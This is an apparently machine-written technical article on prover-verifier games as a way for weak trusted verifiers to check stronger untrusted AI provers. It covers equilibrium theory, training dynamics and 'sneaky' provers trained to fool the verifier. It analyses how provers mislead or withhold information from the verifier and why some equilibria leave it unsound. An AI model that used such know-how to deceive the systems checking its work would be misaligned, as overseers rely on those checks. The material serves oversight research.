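# Which equilibria provers and verifiers reach when they are trained together

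## Provers, verifiers and two kinds of equilibrium

A prover-verifier game is a machine learning method for training two neural networks together. The verifier learns to judge whether claims are correct. The prover, usually the more powerful network, is rewarded when the verifier accepts a claim, whether or not the claim is correct. Researchers hope that this pressure produces a checking procedure that no prover can fool. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game as a way to get reliable answers from systems that nobody has reason to trust. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of a powerful AI system that writes code in ways people cannot follow. A weaker, trusted system, which could not have written the code, has to decide whether it meets the specification.

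Whether the hope is reasonable depends on where the training ends up. In game theory, the points where it might settle are called equilibria, and most of this section is about two kinds of equilibrium and the questions they leave unanswered.

### Interactive proofs

The arrangement is older than its neural version. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described the interactive proof, in which an honest verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited power and may be dishonest. The verifier then accepts or rejects a claim.

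Arora and Barak (2007) explain the idea with soft drinks in their textbook *Computational Complexity*. Marla tells Arthur that she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur flips a coin to decide which drink goes in the left cup and which in the right, and she then tastes both and names them. They do this 50 times. If Marla is bluffing, she has an even chance of being right in any one round, but her chance of being right in all 50 is 1 in 2⁵⁰, which is less than one in a quadrillion. If she gets every round right, Arthur has good grounds for believing her, even though he could not have confirmed her claim by tasting the drinks himself.

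Such a procedure is useful if it has two properties, completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means that some prover can get every true claim accepted. *Soundness* means that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with a small stated probability. In Arora and Barak's formal definition, the verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 when paired with a suitable prover, and a false claim with probability at most 1/3 when paired with any prover. The exact fractions matter little, because repeating the procedure *m* times and taking the majority verdict shrinks both errors exponentially in *m*.

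Hammond and Adam-Day use separate error rates for completeness (ε_c) and soundness (ε_s), and call a proof system valid if it achieves both and their sum is below 1. This last condition rules out verifiers that ignore their input. A verifier that accepts everything has ε_c = 0 and ε_s = 1, and one that flips a coin has ε_c = ε_s = ½.

Completeness requires only one good prover, whereas soundness must hold for every possible prover, including those nobody has built. This difference matters a great deal when the provers and verifiers are neural networks, because a verifier in training is exposed only to the provers that training produces.

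### The game

Anil and colleagues adapt the interactive proof so that two networks can learn it. Each round starts with an input *x* that has a correct label *y*. The prover sees *x* and sends a single message *z*. The verifier sees both *x* and *z* and, without asking any follow-up questions, gives a probability for each possible label. This exchange resembles the simplest kind of proof in complexity theory, in which the prover sends a certificate and the verifier checks it.

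One of their test problems shows how a message might be useful. The input is a 10 × 10 image containing a single red or blue plus sign, and the verifier must decide whether the plus is blue. The verifier can process only part of the image, so it depends on the prover for advice about where to look, though it is free to ignore that advice.

Each player has a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

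L_v = E[ −log p_v(*y* | *x*, *z*) ]

L_p = E[ −log p_v(*y′* | *x*, *z*) ]

Here p_v is the probability the verifier gives a label after seeing the input and the message, and E is an average over inputs and messages. The two formulas differ only in the label they use, which is the true label *y* in the verifier's loss and the label the prover is defending, *y′*, in the prover's loss. In a yes-or-no problem, the prover always defends "yes".

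Suppose the claim is true and the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Both players then have a loss of −ln 0.9, about 0.11, and both would do better if the probability went up. Now suppose the claim is false and the verifier still gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The prover's loss is still 0.11, but the verifier's is −ln 0.1, about 2.30. If the verifier lowers the probability to 0.1, the prover's loss becomes 2.30 and the verifier's becomes 0.11. So the players have the same interest when the claim is true and opposite interests when it is false. The prover's loss grows without limit as the probability of "yes" approaches zero, so a verifier that firmly rejects false claims gives the prover a very large loss.

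That puts two different problems inside one game. On false claims, the two models compete, because the prover is trained to find messages that mislead the verifier and the verifier is trained to catch them. On true claims, they have to coordinate, like two people settling on a common language. A prover gains nothing by sending the position of the blue plus to a verifier that doesn't read positions, and a verifier gains nothing by learning to read positions if the prover doesn't send them. The same weights have to handle both problems. A verifier that ignored all messages would win the contest on false claims but fail to coordinate on true ones.

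### Best responses, and who commits first

A *best response* is a strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the other player. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. The standard alternative is the *Stackelberg equilibrium*, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it for firms competing on quantity. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other, the follower, will see it and best-respond.

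*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) includes a small payoff table for which the two kinds of equilibrium differ. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second. Higher payoffs are better; with losses, lower is better, but nothing else changes.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

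The game's only Nash equilibrium is Up and Left, where each player gets 1. Player 1 does better with Up whatever player 2 does, getting 1 instead of 0 if player 2 goes Left and 3 instead of 2 if player 2 goes Right. Player 2's best response to Up is Left, where player 2 gets 1 instead of 0.

The outcome changes if player 1 commits first, even though the payoffs stay the same. If player 1 commits to Up, player 2 replies Left and player 1 gets 1. If player 1 commits to Down, player 2 replies Right, because that gives player 2 a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and player 1 gets 2. Player 1 therefore commits to Down, and the outcome is (2, 1) instead of the earlier (1, 1).

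Only player 1 gains from committing first in this game. If player 2 commits first, player 1 plays Up in response to any commitment, so player 2 does best by committing to Left, and the outcome is (1, 1) again.

The pair Down and Right is not a Nash equilibrium, because if player 2 plays Right, player 1 can get 3 by switching to Up. The outcome therefore depends on player 1's commitment to Down. Conitzer points out that merely announcing Down would not be enough, since player 2 would expect the switch and play Left. Player 1 can do better still by committing to a random mixture. With Up at 49% and Down at 51%, player 2 still prefers Right, and player 1 averages 2.49. As the probability of Up rises toward 50%, that average approaches 2.5. At exactly 50–50, player 2 is indifferent, and the result depends on how ties are broken. Conitzer's solution has player 2 choose Right, while Hammond and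 Adam-Day define the leader's problem pessimistically, so player 1 must assume that player 2 chooses Left.

In a prover-verifier game, either network can lead. In a *verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium*, the verifier commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the prover will best-respond. In a *prover-leading Stackelberg equilibrium*, the roles are reversed. A verifier that leads is like an examiner who publishes the marking scheme before the candidates begin to study. For a network, committing to a strategy means fixing its weights, and therefore the whole rule by which it turns inputs into messages or messages into verdicts. Whichever network leads, the prover's message still comes before the verdict.

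The choice between Nash and Stackelberg equilibria doesn't matter in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Conitzer notes that the strategies a player would commit to as leader in such a game are the same as that player's Nash strategies, which follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. This result doesn't cover the prover-verifier game, because the two players' losses rise and fall together when a claim is true. Anil and colleagues proved that in this game the choice determines whether an equilibrium has to be a complete and sound protocol.

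### Training two networks at once

A neural network has thousands or billions of adjustable weights, and training changes them in small steps rather than finding a best response directly. At each step, an algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The prover and verifier each have their own loss, and each normally follows its *partial gradient*, the gradient of its own loss with the other player held fixed. The prover's gradient depends on the verifier because the algorithm has to calculate how a small change in the prover's weights would change the message, and how that change in the message would alter the verdict.

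The two steps can be simultaneous or alternating, and the choice can completely change the result. In *simultaneous* updates, both players compute their gradients at the same pair of weights and then both update. In *alternating* updates, one player updates first, and the other computes its gradient against the new weights.

Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, point to the simplest example. One player controls a number *x* and tries to make the product *xy* small, and the other controls *y* and tries to make it large. The only equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. Both players start at 1 and use a step size of 0.5. Under simultaneous updates, the first step leads to (0.5, 1.5) and the second to (−0.25, 1.75). The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a quarter with each step, so the players spiral outward forever. Under alternating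 updates, the first step leads to (0.5, 1.25), because *y* responds to the new *x*. The pair then keeps moving around the ellipse *x*² + *y*² − 0.5*xy* = 1.5, so the players stay close to the equilibrium but never reach it.

For games in which each player's loss curves upward like a bowl in its own variable, Lee and colleagues proved that both methods converge with suitable step sizes and that alternating updates need fewer steps. In *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026) studied zero-sum games with finitely many moves. They proved that, with a small enough fixed step size, the average of all the strategies played under alternating updates approaches equilibrium in every such game, from every starting point, and that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps. The latest strategies, however, may not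 approach equilibrium, and the paper gives a game with two moves per player in which they stay at least a certain distance away whatever the step size. This is a difficulty for anyone who trains a verifier in order to use it, because they normally deploy one set of weights from late in training, not an average over the whole run.

In practice, people alternate between updating the prover and updating the verifier. Anil and colleagues used five verifier updates for each prover update on their smallest problem. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), a system for image classification, also alternates between its provers and its verifier. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses much longer turns, training the models on the prover's side for a whole phase and then the verifier for a whole phase. Each phase starts again from the original models, which have had no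 training on the game. With turns this long, the strategies change in large jumps, so theorems about small steps describe the training only loosely.

A Stackelberg leader takes the follower's reaction into account when choosing. A player that moves first in an alternating round but updates with a partial gradient is not a Stackelberg leader, because a partial gradient holds the other player's parameters fixed.

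### Resting points and destinations

Players at an equilibrium would stay there, but they may never reach it. In *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) studied simultaneous gradient play, in which each player follows its own partial gradient. They showed that this learning process can be attracted to points that are not equilibria of the game, and that some equilibria do not attract it.

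Gradient play stops wherever every player's slope is zero. This is true at every Nash equilibrium in the interior of the strategy space, but also at other points, and some of those attract nearby strategies even though a player could do better by moving away. There are also Nash equilibria that gradient play fails to reach from almost every starting point. A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood, so gradient training can be expected to find at most a *local equilibrium*, where no player gains from a small change of strategy but one might gain from a large change. A game of this kind may have one Nash equilibrium, a continuum of them, or none.

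When a single network is trained, its path always runs downhill on one fixed loss surface, so it cannot return to where it began. The joint path of two networks with different losses can circle because, as Mazumdar and colleagues stress, the networks have no common surface to descend.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that in some games, no fixed rule that maps the players' current strategies to their next ones leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Under such rules, then, economists' common defence of the Nash equilibrium, that players will eventually reach it, fails for those games. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance or remember past play, and network training usually does both. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, add that its main proof relies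 on an unusual game with finely balanced payoffs and on a demanding definition of convergence. For games without such coincidences, they describe rules that always reach a Nash equilibrium. But computing even one step of those rules appears to be intractable, and nobody knows of a rule with easy steps that works in every game. They conjecture that none exists unless finding a Nash equilibrium is itself easy.

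None of these theorems is specifically about provers and verifiers, and a particular game can behave far better than the worst case. But they rule out assuming by default that training will find an equilibrium if it runs long enough. A prover and a verifier trained by gradient steps might settle into a sound protocol, into another equilibrium, such as one in which the verifier ignores the prover's messages, or at a point that is not an equilibrium. They might also cycle indefinitely. The outcome depends on the losses, the order and speed of the updates, and the networks' initial weights.

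## How the order of moves changes the equilibria

In a prover-verifier game, the prover chooses a strategy, the verifier chooses a strategy, and the players learn which problem they face, meaning the input and its correct label. Anil and colleagues considered all eight orders in which these three events can occur. In six of them the events happen one at a time, and in the other two the prover and verifier choose simultaneously, either before or after they learn the problem. The losses are the same in all eight games, but the equilibria are very different.

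For each game, the paper examines whether every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, in which case players who have such a protocol have no reason to leave it. It also examines whether every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol, in which case anyone who reaches an equilibrium can trust it. Completeness and soundness allow no error here, so this section uses "perfect protocol" to mean a prover and verifier that achieve both.

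In this abstract setting, each input has a fixed yes-or-no label, and the prover's strategy is a rule that assigns a message to every input. The verifier has a set of checking rules, each of which turns an input and a message into a yes or a no, and it can choose among them at random. The set includes "always yes", "always no" and, by assumption, at least one rule that belongs to a perfect protocol.

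| Order of events | Is every perfect protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a perfect protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, problem | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | The prover removes all information from its messages |
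| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | The verifier hard-codes the answer |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier hard-codes the answer |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier hard-codes the answer |
| Problem, both players at once | No | No | The verifier hard-codes the answer |

### When the verifier sees the problem first

In four of the eight games, the verifier chooses its rule after it learns the problem, so it doesn't need the prover. It can choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever is correct for that problem, and its loss is zero. Anil and colleagues call this the trivial verifier. Its rule is useless on the next problem, and choosing it requires already having the answer.

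This explains why an equilibrium in these games need not be a perfect protocol. The other "No" in those four rows is harder to justify, because a perfect protocol still seems to be an equilibrium. It gives the verifier zero loss on whatever problem comes up, and the prover can't do better by changing its message. However, useless protocols can be equilibria too.

Ordinary training mostly avoids this failure, because one set of weights has to judge many different problems. A verifier large enough to memorise the answers to its training problems could still fail this way.

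### When the prover leads

Anil and colleagues use a small game to show what goes wrong when the prover leads. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prover always claims that it is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The prover either sends the input itself (the informative strategy) or always sends 2 (the silent strategy). The verifier can mix three rules: accept only message 1, accept everything, or accept nothing.

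An informative prover and a verifier that accepts only message 1 form a perfect protocol. But suppose the prover leads and commits to being informative. The verifier's best response is to accept only message 1, so it is right every time, and the prover's loss is

½(−log 1) + ½(−log 0) = ∞

The infinite term comes from the false claims, which the verifier rejects with certainty. If the prover commits to silence instead, the verifier learns nothing and can do no better than accept half the time. It does this by mixing "accept everything" and "accept nothing" equally. With logarithms to base 2, the prover's loss is

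½(−log₂ ½) + ½(−log₂ ½) = 1 bit

So the prover commits to silence. In the equilibrium of this game, the verifier accepts half of the true claims and half of the false ones, and the perfect protocol is not an equilibrium. The paper calls this failure "flood the zone", after the media tactic of putting out so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

The prover's loss doesn't have to be infinite for silence to be better. A prover that revealed only a little information would also do worse than a silent one. After each message, a verifier that minimises its log loss accepts with probability equal to the chance that the claim is true given that message. Half of the claims are true, so this probability averages ½ over all messages, whatever the prover reveals. Information only makes the verifier more confident about some claims and less confident about others, which raises the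 prover's average loss because the penalty for low probabilities is so steep. If half of the messages leave the verifier 90% confident and the other half leave it 10% confident, the prover's loss is ½(0.15 + 3.32), or about 1.74 bits. Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of an upward-curving function is at least the function of the average, extends this to every informative strategy.

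A leading prover strictly prefers silence only because its loss is a curved function of the probability of rejection. If the loss were simply that probability, the prover would have the same loss whatever it revealed.

Letting the prover lead makes sense in some protocols. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deliberately has its prover, Alice, lead and the other player, Bob, follow. An Alice that always answers correctly wins against any Bob, however much computing power he has, so she loses nothing by committing to honesty. The theory also relies on a strategy for Bob that can be constructed only after Alice's strategy is fixed, so Bob has to follow. In the three-message game, by contrast, a prover that commits to honesty exposes every false claim it has to defend.

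### When both choose at once

If the players choose their strategies simultaneously and learn the problem afterwards, the relevant equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. Every perfect protocol is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The verifier is always right, so its loss is already zero. The prover can't do better on true claims, which the verifier accepts with certainty, or on false claims, which the verifier rejects whatever message the prover sends.

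The converse fails, as the three-message game again shows. Suppose the prover is silent and the verifier accepts half the time regardless of the message. If the prover alone becomes informative, nothing changes, because the verifier isn't using the messages. If the verifier alone switches to accepting only message 1, it never receives that message, so it rejects every true claim with certainty and its loss rises from 1 bit to infinity. The original strategies are therefore best responses to each other and form a Nash equilibrium, though it is neither complete nor sound.

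An equilibrium like this, in which the messages carry no information and the verifier ignores them, is called a *babbling equilibrium*. No player can adopt a protocol alone, so Anil and colleagues describe the failure as a coordination problem. But only the verifier would benefit from the perfect protocol, which would cut its loss from 1 bit to zero and raise the prover's from 1 bit to infinity.

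### Why it helps if the verifier leads

The babbling equilibrium persists because the verifier has to take the prover's uninformative messages as given. A verifier that moves first can instead commit to reading the messages, which gives the prover a reason to send useful ones.

Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier chooses its strategy before the prover does and before learning the problem, the equilibria are exactly the perfect protocols. The argument is simplest if the prover learns the problem before choosing its message.

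Every perfect protocol is an equilibrium. Suppose the verifier commits to the checking rule from a perfect protocol. When the claim is true, at least one message is certain to convince the verifier, and the prover sends such a message because doing so minimizes its loss. When the claim is false, no message can convince the verifier. The verifier is right in both cases, so its loss is zero and no other commitment could do better.

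In any equilibrium, the verifier's loss must be zero, because it could have had zero loss by committing to the perfect rule. It must therefore give the correct label a probability of 1 on every problem that can come up. On true claims, this means that the prover's message convinces the verifier with certainty, which is completeness. On false claims, no message can have even a small chance of acceptance. If one did, the prover would send it or a better one, because the alternative is certain rejection and an infinite loss. The verifier would then sometimes be wrong, and its loss would be above zero. The verifier is therefore also sound.

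The second half of this argument doesn't work for Nash equilibria. The verifier in a babbling equilibrium also has a loss above zero, but it can't lower that loss by changing its own strategy while the prover's stays the same.

### What happens when the prover is indifferent

Anil and colleagues state the same theorem for a prover that chooses its whole strategy before it sees the problem. This is closer to how a network works, since training fixes its weights before it receives a new input. But the result then depends on which strategy the prover picks when several are equally good. The paper avoids this question by assuming that equilibria are unique.

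Suppose the verifier in the three-message game commits to accepting only message 1. When the input is 0, which happens half the time, the verifier rejects the claim with certainty. The prover's average loss is therefore infinite whether it is informative or silent, so it has no reason to prefer either. If the prover is silent, the verifier also rejects all the true claims. Under Hammond and Adam-Day's pessimistic rule for ties, the verifier has to expect silence, so it wouldn't make this commitment, and the perfect protocol is no longer an equilibrium.

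The theorem also fails if we assume that the prover breaks ties in the verifier's favour. For example, a verifier might always reject one false claim, A, but accept another, B, if it receives one particular message. The prover's average loss is infinite because of A, so it gains nothing by sending that message. If it doesn't send it, the verifier has zero loss and the players are at an equilibrium, even though the verifier is unsound.

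Both difficulties come from the infinite loss, and they disappear if the verifier randomizes slightly. Suppose it uses "accept only message 1" 98% of the time, and "accept everything" and "accept nothing" 1% of the time each. It then accepts message 1 with probability 99% and any other message with probability 1%. An informative prover has an average loss of about 3.33 bits and a silent one about 6.64, so the prover is no longer indifferent between the two. The verifier's loss is only 0.0145 bits.

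The verifier could reduce that loss further by moving closer to certainty, but the prover's preference disappears at complete certainty, as it does at the 50–50 mixture in Conitzer's example. Training often keeps the verifier away from complete certainty. For example, Anil and colleagues trained the verifier with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence, on the task of finding a blue plus sign.

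### When a good commitment is not a Nash equilibrium

Together, the two theorems imply that every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because it is a perfect protocol and every perfect protocol is a Nash equilibrium. Anil and colleagues relied on this in their experiments. Solving for a Stackelberg equilibrium directly means calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier, which often takes a lot of computation. They instead looked for a Nash equilibrium and then checked whether it was also verifier-leading.

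In general, leading doesn't have this property. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) studied two-player games in which one player can commit to a strategy, including a random mixture. They proved that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as that player's Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. They compared sets because a game may have several equilibria of each kind. The theorem doesn't imply that the leader's commitment is part of a Nash equilibrium. For example, player 1's commitment to Down in Conitzer's payoff table is not part of one.

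The corollary holds for perfect protocols because a verifier with zero loss cannot gain by switching. Without a perfect protocol, the verifier may do best by committing to a rule that it would later gain by abandoning. The 98% commitment is a small example. Once the prover is informative, the verifier could cut its loss from 0.0145 bits to zero by becoming fully certain, but the prover is informative because the verifier committed to remaining slightly uncertain. In a game where even the best protocol makes frequent mistakes, the gain from switching could be much larger, and a search confined to Nash equilibria could miss the verifier's best commitment.

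von Stengel and Zamir also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. This matters for games with several independent provers, where the value of leading needs its own proof.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the game to language models that solve school mathematics problems. Their prover writes out a solution with a final answer instead of always arguing for "yes", because the answer could be any number. The verifier then scores the solution from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct.

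The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its *helpful* role and of incorrect ones in its *sneaky* role. One model plays both roles, and an instruction specifies which, so the game still counts as a two-player game in the theory.

Write *h*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) for the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem *x*, *v* for the verifier's score, and *c* for correctness, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The verifier tries to maximise

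R_V = −½ E[ℓ(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))] − ½ E[ℓ(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)))]

The loss ℓ is zero when the score matches the correctness exactly, and positive otherwise. The prover tries to maximise

R_P = ½ E[r(*v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)), *c*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))] + ½ E[r(*v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)), 1 − *c*(*x*, *s*(*x*)))]

The second argument of the reward r is 1 if the solution fits the role and 0 if it doesn't. The reward can take any form that meets two conditions:

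- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that doesn't, however convincing either may be.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

A simple reward that meets both conditions is 1 + *v* for a solution that fits the role and 0 for one that doesn't. A sneaky prover then gets 2 for a wrong solution that completely convinces the verifier, 1 for a wrong solution that the verifier completely rejects, and 0 for a correct solution. A helpful prover never gains by replacing a correct solution with a more persuasive wrong one.

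Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the prover can use any deterministic rule for turning problems into solutions, the verifier-leading equilibria again correspond to complete and sound protocols. A protocol is complete if the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each of those solutions a score of 1. It is sound if the verifier gives every incorrect solution a score of 0. The proof resembles the earlier one. At an equilibrium the verifier has zero loss, and if any incorrect solution had a score above 0, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it.

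Unlike the theorem of Anil and colleagues, this one isn't limited to log losses or yes-or-no answers, and it covers a family of losses and rewards. The rewards are also finite, so a sneaky prover that is certain to be rejected on one problem can still gain on the others, and the difficulty with claims A and B doesn't arise.

However, this definition of completeness requires the helpful prover to get every problem right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* drops that requirement. A fixed model, the solver, produces an answer, and a second model, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check. Completeness then requires only that the verifier accept the translator's solution when its answer is correct. The paper proves that the verifier-leading equilibria are the cases in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier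 is complete and sound. This describes real models better, since the solver in the paper's experiments got 57% of the test problems right.

### What the proofs assume

Every proof that equilibria are sound when the verifier leads assumes that some verifier can achieve zero loss. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* explicitly takes the existence of a perfect classifier as known. If the verifier can be any function, a perfect one exists, since it could solve each problem itself and compare the answers, but it wouldn't need a readable solution. The game is motivated by the case where the verifier is too weak to solve the problems. In that case, the existence of a perfect checking rule is a substantial assumption, and the theorems don't help to establish it.

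Perfection also limits which problems the game can handle. Hammond and Adam-Day note that any problem with an interactive proof that has no soundness error belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. Much of the power of interactive proofs comes from allowing a small chance of error. Hammond and Adam-Day also show that once errors are possible, a valid protocol for the game of Anil and colleagues need not be an equilibrium.

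The proofs also assume that if some message would fool the verifier about one false claim, the prover can start sending it for that claim without changing any of its other messages. A neural network can't always do this, because the same weights produce all its messages. If fooling the verifier about one false claim made the prover less convincing on ten true ones, the prover's best response might be not to exploit the flaw. The verifier would then have zero loss but still be unsound, and a different prover could exploit it. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same model family, arguing that people need a verifier to be robust to the models they actually ask for answers. This narrows the guarantee, but provers in that family still can't always change one message without changing others. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models can produce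 only some of the mappings the theorem assumes, and that the models' outputs are random, while the theorem assumes deterministic ones.

The guarantee also covers only problems with a positive probability of coming up, a restriction that Kirchner and colleagues state explicitly in their proof. Problems with zero probability don't affect the average loss, so a verifier can have zero loss and still misjudge them. In training, the verifier's loss comes from a finite set of examples, which is much smaller than the set of problems it may later have to judge.

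The equilibria in these theorems are global, but gradient training is likely to find only local ones. At a local equilibrium, the prover may have tried only messages similar to those it already sends, so a very different message might still fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and that they look for an approximate local one.

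## One game in which two gradients lead to opposite outcomes

In the three-message game, the prover had only two strategies, informative and silent, so training had no gradient to follow. Anil and colleagues also solved a version in which the prover can be partly informative. They proved that gradient descent leads to honest disclosure if the prover uses its partial gradient, and to silence if it uses its *total gradient*, which also accounts for how the verifier's response changes the prover's loss. The rules, losses and starting point can be identical in both cases.

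### A channel that can erase but not lie

The game is named after the binary erasure channel, a communication line that either delivers a bit correctly or loses it. As in the three-message game, the prover sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and claims that it is 1, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can send only the true bit or a blank. A message of 1 therefore proves the claim, a message of 0 refutes it, and a blank could come from either bit.

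The prover's strategy consists of two probabilities, *a* and *b*. When the bit is 1, the prover sends 1 with probability *a* and a blank otherwise. When the bit is 0, it sends 0 with probability *b* and a blank otherwise. Full disclosure is *a* = *b* = 1, and silence is *a* = *b* = 0. The verifier's strategy consists of the probabilities q₁, q₀ and q₂ that it assigns to the bit being 1 after receiving a 1, a 0 and a blank, respectively.

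### The verifier's best response

Suppose a message leaves a chance π that the bit is 1. The verifier picks the *q* that minimises

−(π + λ) log *q* − (1 − π + λ) log(1 − *q*)

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary log loss. A small positive λ adds label smoothing. Setting the slope to zero gives *q* = (π + λ)/(1 + 2λ).

For a message of 1, π is 1, and for a message of 0, π is 0. A blank is sometimes a withheld 1 and sometimes a withheld 0, in the proportions 1 − *a* to 1 − *b*, so π is (1 − *a*)/(2 − *a* − *b*). The verifier's best response is therefore

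q₁ = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ)

q₀ = λ/(1 + 2λ)

q₂ = [1 − *a* + λ(2 − *a* − *b*)] / [(2 − *a* − *b*)(1 + 2λ)]

With λ = 0.05, q₁ is about 0.955 and q₀ is about 0.045. Only q₂ depends on the prover's strategy. At *a* = *b* = 0.5, a blank is equally likely to hide either bit, so q₂ is 0.5.

### Two slopes at the same point

Anil and colleagues add up the prover's losses for the two bits instead of averaging them. With natural logarithms, the total is

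L = −*a* log q₁ − *b* log q₀ − (2 − *a* − *b*) log q₂

The partial gradient holds the verifier's three numbers fixed:

∂L/∂*a* = log q₂ − log q₁

∂L/∂*b* = log q₂ − log q₀

At *a* = *b* = 0.5, these slopes are log(0.5/0.955) = −0.65 and log(0.5/0.045) = +2.40. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises *a* and lowers *b*. The prover then shows the bit more often when the bit supports the claim and less often when it doesn't.

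The process then reinforces itself. As *a* rises and *b* falls, a larger share of the blanks hide zeros, so the verifier trusts blanks less and the prover has a stronger reason to show its ones. If both numbers move in small steps of the same relative size and the verifier always best-responds, *b* reaches 0 when *a* is about 0.75, and *a* then climbs to 1.

The total gradient also includes the effect of *a* and *b* on q₂. This adds

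(1 − *b*) / [1 − *a* + λ(2 − *a* − *b*)]

to the slope for *a*, and subtracts

(1 − *a*) / [1 − *a* + λ(2 − *a* − *b*)]

from the slope for *b*. At the starting point both corrections are 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The total slopes are therefore +0.26 for *a* and +1.49 for *b*, and descent lowers both.

The two gradients point in the same direction for *b* and in opposite directions for *a*. Suppose the prover raises *a* from 0.50 to 0.51. If the verifier didn't react, the prover's loss would fall by about 0.0065. But a blank is now slightly less credible, so the verifier lowers q₂, which applies to every blank the prover sends, including those that hide a zero. The lower q₂ adds about 0.0091 to the prover's loss, for a net rise of about 0.0026.

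| | Partial gradient | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for *a* at *a* = *b* = 0.5 | −0.65 | +0.26 |
| Slope for *b* at *a* = *b* = 0.5 | +2.40 | +1.49 |
| Where descent ends | *a* = 1, *b* below 1 | *a* = *b* = 0 |
| Prover's summed loss at the start | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| Prover's summed loss at the end | 3.14 | 1.39 |

The prover that follows its partial gradient finishes with a higher loss than it started with. On the path described above, its loss first falls to about 1.86, because hiding zeros helps the prover even after the verifier reacts. The loss starts to rise shortly before *b* reaches 0 and keeps rising as *a* climbs to 1. Each step of that climb would lower the prover's loss if the verifier stayed fixed, but the verifier comes to trust blanks less, which raises the loss by more than the step lowers it.

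The starting point and the value of λ don't affect this pattern. If *u* is the correction to the slope for *a*, and *w* the correction to the slope for *b*, the total slopes simplify to *u* − log(1 + *u*) and −log(1 − *w*) − *w*. Both are positive whenever *a* and *b* are below 1, because log(1 + *t*) is less than *t* for every nonzero *t*. A prover that uses its total gradient therefore keeps withholding more until it is silent. Silence also gives the lower loss for every λ. The loss under disclosure is −log(q₁q₀). Since q₁ and q₀ are probabilities that add up to 1, their product is at most ¼, so this loss is at least log 4, or 1.39, which is the loss under silence.

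The contrast is even sharper at the honest end of the game. When *a* = 1 and *b* is below 1, the partial slope for *a* is −3.04, which keeps the prover at *a* = 1. The total slope is +16.96, so a prover that accounted for the verifier's response would immediately move away from *a* = 1.

### Where *b* stops

The convergence theorem for the simultaneous game requires the prover to start by sending every permitted message with some positive probability. From any such start, with what Anil and colleagues call reasonable learning rates, the prover ends up always sending 1 when the bit is 1, and the verifier gives a high probability only to that message. The theorem does not cover how often the prover reveals a zero.

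Once *a* is 1, every blank hides a zero, so the verifier gives a blank the same 4.5% that it gives a message of 0. The prover then gains nothing by switching between the two, so its partial slope for *b* is zero and *b* stops changing. Starting from *a* = *b* = 0.9, with the same small steps as before, *b* stops at about 0.77. Each value of *b* below 1 gives a different Nash equilibrium.

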